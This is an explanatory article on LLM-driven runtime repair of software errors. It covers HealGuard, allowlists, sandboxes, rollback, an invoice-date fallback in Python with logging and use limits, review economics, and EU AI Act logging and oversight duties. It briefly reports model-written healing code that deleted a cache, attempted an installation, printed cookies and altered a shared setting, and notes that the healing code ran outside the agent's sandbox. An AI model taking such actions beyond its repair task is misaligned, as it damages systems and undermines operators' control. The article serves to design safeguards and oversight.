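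According to the published rates for Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, the setting that did best, 101 of the 265 runs continued to the end without HealGuard, and 76 of those passed their tests. HealGuard would have blocked 16 of the 101, including 14 that had passed. The share of continued runs with a wrong result would have risen from 25% to 27%. HealGuard checks where a repaired value goes, not whether it is right, so an operator cannot count on it to reduce wrong results.

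The researchers argue that the false alarms are acceptable because an unsafe repair can cause permanent damage, while a wrongly blocked one only brings back the original exception. This is a good argument when the program would have crashed anyway. It is weaker if the healing code has already changed something before HealGuard blocks it, because the program then has both the original exception and an altered state.

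All of these figures come from applying the checks to saved runs. HealGuard never stopped a live program in the experiments, so the figures do not show how agents would respond to a rejected repair or whether the wrappers would act in time. The constructed cases also left out the HealCore check. The measured slowdown from the code added to the program's functions was 1.8%, not counting the taint analysis.

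### Other ways to limit a repair

HealGuard allows a wide range of repairs and then tracks their effects. Other methods limit what the healing code can do, or undo what it did afterwards.

| Method | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of repair types | Kinds of change that the developers have not approved | An approved change with a wrong value |
| Prepared repair functions | Any action outside the functions | The model chooses the wrong function or the wrong input |
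| Sandbox | Changes to files, networks and programs outside it | A wrong value returns to the program |
| Rollback | Lasting changes to anything the program can restore | Nobody notices the error, or the effect is already outside the program |

An allowlist of the kind Sun and colleagues suggest could have prevented the cache deletion, the attempted installation and the printing of cookies, as long as it did not permit file deletion, new programs or printing. It would probably have allowed the change to the Pillow setting, because turning on a setting is an assignment. Allowlists can also depend on where a value is stored, so developers could permit assignments to local variables but forbid changes to settings shared by the whole program.

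Sun and colleagues propose a stricter limit, in which the model can use only functions that developers wrote in advance, such as one that saves data the program would otherwise lose. The invoice program might offer one function that sets an invoice aside and another that fills in its date. The date function could reject any date whose numbers do not appear on the invoice, which would catch an invented date but not a swapped day and month. However, developers must foresee what kinds of repair they will need, although they still don't have to foresee each error. A model limited to a toolkit written for invoices, for example, could not have found the missing matplotlib renderer.

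Healer can run healing code in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. This protects other files, but the program still receives the date that the model chose. Some repairs also need access outside the sandbox. In the SOS example, the healing code had to create a real directory, so the repair would have been useless in a sandbox without disk access.

Which part of the system the sandbox contains also matters. In the HealBench experiments, Codex worked in a sandbox with read-only access to its copy of the project. Its healing code ran outside that sandbox, through a separate tool without this restriction. The code ran in a container, but the setup did not explicitly turn off network access.

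Rollback can also undo a failed repair, and Sun and colleagues suggest it as a backup for Healer. HealBench does not include it, even though the code an agent runs to inspect values can itself change the program's objects. Restoring the program's earlier state whenever HealGuard rejected a repair would solve the problem with the Pillow setting. But a wrong date that raises no exception will not trigger a rollback.

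Rollback cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so a program could hold back such actions after a repair until ordinary code or a person has checked them. Sun and colleagues also propose a "comfort zone", which would limit Healer to parts of a program where a mistake does little harm, such as the user interface. In the invoice program, the zone could include the page that displays an invoice but not the code that pays it. If the two parts run as separate processes with separate accounts, healing code on the display page has no access to the bank, whatever the model writes.

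## Recording, testing and reviewing fallbacks

Limits on a repair can reduce the damage it does, but the program also has to record each fallback so that operators know a repair took place.

### An invoice function with a visible fallback

This version of the invoice function still asks a model about dates it cannot read, but it leaves a record each time:

```python
import logging, re
from collections import Counter
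from dataclasses import dataclass
from datetime import date, datetime

PARSER_VERSION = "7"
MAX_USES = 1000            # for each parser version
uses = Counter()

class UnknownDateFormat(Exception):
    pass

@dataclass
class DateResult:
    value: date
    origin: str            # "parser" or the name of a model
    error: str | None = None

def parse_date(text):
    for line in text.splitlines():
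        if line.startswith("Date:"):
            value = line.removeprefix("Date:").strip()
            try:
                return datetime.strptime(value, "%Y-%m-%d").date()
            except ValueError as error:
                raise UnknownDateFormat(value) from error
    raise ValueError("invoice has no date line")

def invoice_date(text, invoice_id):
    try:
        return DateResult(parse_date(text), "parser")
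    except UnknownDateFormat as error:
        cause = re.sub(r"\d", "9", str(error))
        uses[cause] += 1
        logging.warning("date fallback: invoice %s, parser %s, %r",
                        invoice_id, PARSER_VERSION, error)
        if uses.total() > MAX_USES:
            raise
        if uses[cause] == 1:
            open_ticket(cause, invoice_id)
        answer = ask_model(text)
        return DateResult(answer.value, answer.model, repr(error))
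```

`ask_model` now returns both the date and the name of the model that answered. The line that sets `cause` replaces every digit with a 9, so 03/04/2026 and 17/05/2026 both count as "99/99/9999".

| Part of the code | What the operator can see |
|---|---|
| `except UnknownDateFormat` | Any other error, such as a missing date line, as an ordinary exception |
| `origin` | Which dates in the ledger came from a model, and from which one |
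| `error` | The text the parser could not read, next to the date the model chose |
| `uses` | How often each date format has needed the model |
| `MAX_USES` | An exception for every further unreadable date once the total passes the limit |
| `open_ticket` | A repair task for each new format, with an example invoice |

Once it reaches the limit, the function re-raises the original exception, and the calling program can set the invoice aside for a person. If the model's provider is down, `ask_model` raises its own exception, and Python prints it along with the parser's.

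The function no longer returns a plain date, so old code that adds thirty days to the result will fail until a developer changes it to use `issued.value`. This is a small nuisance, but it makes the developer decide what to do with `origin`. The program should also save `origin` and `error` in the ledger, because a warning in a log is easy to miss and somebody may delete the log before anyone questions the payment.

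The counter here is stored in the memory of one process. A restart resets it to zero, and ten servers would allow 10,000 uses between them, so a real service would keep the count in a shared database.

### The rate to watch

The number of errors left after recovery can fall even as the parser gets worse, so a better measure is the share of invoices that need the fallback, split by cause, parser version and model. If that share rises from 1% to 6% on the day version 8 goes live, the new parser is probably the cause. If it rises for one date format under every version, a large supplier has probably changed its invoices.

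AWS teams similarly track their overall retry rate and get an alarm when retries become frequent. Retries can go unused for months and then start during a failure nobody has tested. A post on tianpan.co suggests writing down what each fallback is allowed to hide. For example, a retry may hide a brief refusal by an overloaded provider, but not a quota that falls short every day. The post also recommends an alarm on how fast the rate is rising, which would catch a change before the total looks worrying. This is a practitioner's advice, without measurements to support it.

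The limit itself can come from the number of wrong results the company is willing to accept. If *f* is the share of invoices that use the fallback and *W* the share of those that get a wrong date, the share of all invoices with a hidden wrong date is

*S* = *f* × *W*

Suppose the company handles 100,000 invoices a month, releases a new parser every month, and can tolerate 100 wrong dates from the model. If it expects the model to be wrong 10% of the time, it can allow the fallback on 1% of invoices, or 1,000 uses, which is the value of `MAX_USES` in the code. The 10% is a guess, so the company has to check it.

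### Checking a sample against the truth

By the end of the month, the fallback has supplied 1,000 dates. The company picks 100 at random and finds the true date of each from the delivery note, the contract or the supplier. Asking a second model to read the same invoice would not be enough, because the invoice may not contain the true date. The person checking should write down the date before looking at the model's, or they will tend to read an ambiguous date the way the model did.

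Suppose 8 of the 100 dates are wrong. The best estimate is that 80 of the 1,000 are wrong, which is within the limit of 100. But with a sample of only 100, the 95% range runs from about 4% to 15%, or from 40 to 150 wrong dates, so the company cannot yet say that it has met its limit. Checking four times as many invoices would roughly halve the width of this range. Even if all 100 dates had been right, up to about 3% of the rest could still be wrong.

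If the eight errors all come from one American supplier, the company should correct every invoice from that supplier and add its format to the parser. If they come from eight suppliers, the model may be the problem. A random sample can miss a rare but expensive mistake, so it makes sense to check all the largest invoices separately and leave them out of the estimate.

Less formal checks can also find many problems. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and this kept finding more problems than the automated checks. Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. This review found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs of its own and once wrongly reported that a text had been cut short.

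### Testing the code that handles errors

Sampling finds mistakes after they happen. Fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds, can find some of them earlier.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence for testing error handlers. It examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used data storage and processing systems, including Cassandra, HBase and Redis. It classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost access to the system or their data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of 25% of the less severe failures.

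Many of the mistakes were simple:

| What was wrong with the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| It caught too many kinds of exception and shut the system down | 8% |
| It contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way that any test of the handler would have revealed | 23% |
| It had a more complex bug | 34% |

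Simple tests or a careful reading of the code could have caught the failures in the first four rows, which add up to 58%. HBase, for example, tried to split a large table in two and removed the old table's entry. The split then failed, but the handler only wrote "split failed" to the log, and the program went on without either the old table or the new ones, losing the data.

The 92% figure comes from only 48 catastrophic cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The study also left out the errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so it cannot show how often handlers fail. It counted a failure as catastrophic only when most users lost access or data. Just one of the 44 failures that gave an incorrect result met that definition, so the study provides little evidence about believable wrong answers, which are the main danger with a language model.

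Its advice on testing still applies. Most fault injection starts the whole system and causes errors at various points. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler and working backwards to an input that reaches it, because the remaining bugs often need a rare series of events. For the invoice function, this is easy:

```python
def test_slashes_use_the_fallback():
    result = invoice_date("Date: 03/04/2026", "test-1")
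    assert result.origin != "parser"
    assert "03/04/2026" in result.error

def test_missing_date_raises_an_exception():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        invoice_date("Total: 1250.00", "test-2")
```

For these tests, a developer would replace `ask_model` with a stand-in that returns a fixed date. Other stand-ins can time out, return a date with a thirteenth month, or return a believable but wrong date. The function will accept a wrong date if it is valid, and seeing this happen in a test helps the team understand the problem before a supplier encounters it.

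The researchers also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches Java code for empty handlers, "TODO" comments in handlers, and handlers that catch too many kinds of error and then shut the system down. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. Aspirator would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems, but the team derived its rules from those failures, so it would probably do less well on new ones. It would not flag a handler that calls a model and returns a normal-looking answer.

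### Breaking the system to test the checks

A test can also pass because it checks nothing. On Wu's assistant, 67 checks (about 8% of the total) had no code to run. Wu found them through sabotage validation. After adding a check, Wu breaks the system in the way the check should detect, confirms that the check fails, and undoes the damage. One new check kept passing on the broken system, which led Wu to the other 67. The same practice exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and always found it, because the check itself contained the phrase.

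A developer can check the second invoice test the same way, by temporarily changing `except UnknownDateFormat` to `except Exception`. The function will then call the model for an invoice with no date line, and the test should fail. If it still passes, it doesn't protect against this mistake.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's daily audit would have fully caught none of them beforehand, though it gave a partial warning of two. Twelve involved a kind of problem that no check had ever covered. Wu added new checks after each incident, and in 13 cases (87%) these would block at least half of the ways the same problem could return.

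The zero is weaker evidence against the audit than it seems, because the collection included only incidents in which the system had already failed without setting off an alarm. Problems that the audit caught early could not appear in it. The 87% is a judgement by Wu and the model that helped build the checks, not a count of repeat failures that the checks caught. Still, both figures are consistent with checks that guard only against known failures. Somebody has to find each new kind first, usually by reading the output.

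Wu found that the lesson from a failure lasts only if it becomes an automatic check. Wu fixed a script that had failed because it used a library without importing it, but two days later an automated tool put the same mistake into eight other scripts. When Wu turned a rule into an automatic search of all the code, there were no recorded repeats of the mistake, although eight weeks is a short time to judge.

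### Should there be a fallback at all?

Recording, testing and reviewing fallbacks takes work, and AWS argues that the effort is usually better spent making the main code more reliable. Besides hidden bugs, its engineers find that fallbacks in distributed systems, which run on many machines, are very hard to test. The failure that matters may happen only when several machines break at once, as Amazon's caches did. Fallbacks can also fail, and in Amazon's experience they often spread an outage and slow recovery.

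AWS prefers to return the error to the calling program, which can try again, or to deliver data before anyone needs it. For instance, it sends access credentials to its servers in advance, and these stay valid for many hours, so a brief delivery failure does no harm.

Sun and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that developers cannot foresee every error and a crash can destroy work. For example, the SOS tool loses the logs it has collected when it crashes because a directory already exists. They accept that a model may make things worse, so they propose limiting Healer to a low-risk "comfort zone". They also suggest that the program keep detailed error logs for developers and warn users to treat its output with caution.

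The two positions overlap more than they seem to. AWS is writing about services that many customers depend on, and it accepts that fallbacks on a single machine may be a reasonable trade-off. Sun and colleagues do not propose healing a payment system. Their argument fits a tool like SOS well, since it runs on one computer and has a person waiting for the result.

They conflict over features that look harmless but share resources with the rest of the system. The shipping speeds on Amazon's site were a minor part of the page, where Sun and colleagues would allow a repair. But the fallback for this feature used the same database as the fulfilment centres. So a developer has to consider how important a feature is, what its fallback uses, and what would happen if every copy of the program used that fallback at once.

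For the invoice program, the shared resource is the model provider. Normally, 1% of invoices need the model. If a popular accounting program changes its date format, that share could rise to 50%, and the company might use up a quota that its customer service also relies on. `MAX_USES` limits how often the program calls the model, but invoices past the limit have to wait for a person.

If a fallback is essential, AWS says to use it as often as possible in normal operation, so that it becomes as dependable as the main method. The company could send the model a small share of the invoices that the parser can already read and compare the two dates. This would quickly reveal a provider outage, a withdrawn model or a change in the model's reply format. But the comparison would overstate the model's accuracy, because dates the parser can read are not ambiguous.

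tianpan.co recommends the reverse test, which is to turn off one fallback at a time in a copy of the service that receives real requests but whose answers nobody uses. If `MAX_USES` is set to zero in such a copy, the number of exceptions shows how much of the work depends on the model.

### Approval before or review afterwards

Some repairs can go ahead and wait for review, while others should wait for a person. It depends mostly on whether a later review could still undo the effect:

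| Repair | When to review it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A label on a page that displays an invoice | Afterwards, in a sample | A mistake affects little and is easy to correct |
| A date in the ledger | Afterwards, but before the payment | The entry can change until the money leaves |
| A setting that affects the whole program | Beforehand | Later work may depend on it before anyone looks |
| A change to the source code | Beforehand, with tests | It applies to every later run |
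| A payment, a deletion or an email | Beforehand | Undoing the repair does not undo the effect |

In the invoice example, the program can use the model's date immediately and have a person check it any time before the payment, which is due thirty days after the issue date. The program needs to hold only the payment until that check, and only if `origin` is not "parser". It should still hold the payment if the model picks a date so early that payment is due immediately.

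Waiting has a cost, too. If a service is down at three in the morning, approval may take hours. A rough rule is to require approval when

*c* × *W* × *H* > *D*

where *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong repair, *W* the chance that the repair is wrong, *H* the harm that nobody can undo later, and *D* the cost of the delay and the reviewer's time. Suppose a wrong payment causes €200 of harm, 8% of the repairs are wrong and each approval costs €5. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes saves €14.40 per repair, so approval is worthwhile. One who catches 20% saves only €3.20. In that case it is better to set the invoice aside without a repair than to let the payment go through unchecked, unless setting it aside costs more than the €16 of harm to expect from an unreviewed repair.

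The reviewer's attention is therefore as important as the rule. People tend to check a machine less carefully when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Practice alone did not remove it. That research is mostly about fields such as aviation. The experiments with Healer, HealBench and DaiFu did not measure how well people judge a model's repairs, so the right value of *c* is unknown.

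Needless requests probably make people review less carefully. Only about a quarter of HealGuard's flags on a complete set of runs were right, and a person who had to review them could easily fall into the habit of approving every repair. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy specialists' association IAPP, criticises the belief that there is nothing to worry about once a human looks over an AI system's work.

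Reviewing similar cases together would save time. At two minutes each, 1,000 separate approvals a month would take about 33 hours. If 60 invoices from one supplier have dates with slashes, a reviewer can decide once whether that supplier writes the day first, instead of approving 60 dates.

A company can also measure *c*, much as Wu tests automatic checks. It can add 20 repairs it knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue, making sure that none can take effect. If the reviewer approves 12 and rejects the other 8, *c* is about 40%, though 20 cases give only a rough estimate. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record when people overrule an AI system and to look for patterns. If the monthly sample shows that a model is wrong 8% of the time and a reviewer never overrules it, the reviews are not working.

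### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A recruitment program that asks a model to fill in an applicant's work history when it cannot read a CV would probably count as high-risk, while an ordinary invoice program probably would not.

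The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must also include certain details, among them the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention exceptions or fallbacks. But if the recruitment program logged only the CV and the final score, nobody could tell from the log that a model had supplied part of the history, so a fallback seems to be the kind of event the article is meant to cover.

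If a model repairs a program by rewriting its source code, the change might also count as a substantial modification under the Act. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects whether the system complies with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Article 14 covers human oversight, which, according to DLA Piper's summary, must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and detect anomalies. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. Operators can hardly do any of this for a fallback's result if they don't know the fallback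 ran. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each repair in advance.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs are not enough for work that people and AI systems share. These logs record inputs, outputs and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. For a repaired invoice, the log would also need to record who reviewed the date, what they saw and whether they changed it.

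These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Adding a language-model fallback to an older system could count as a significant change, and the whole system would then have to meet the requirements.
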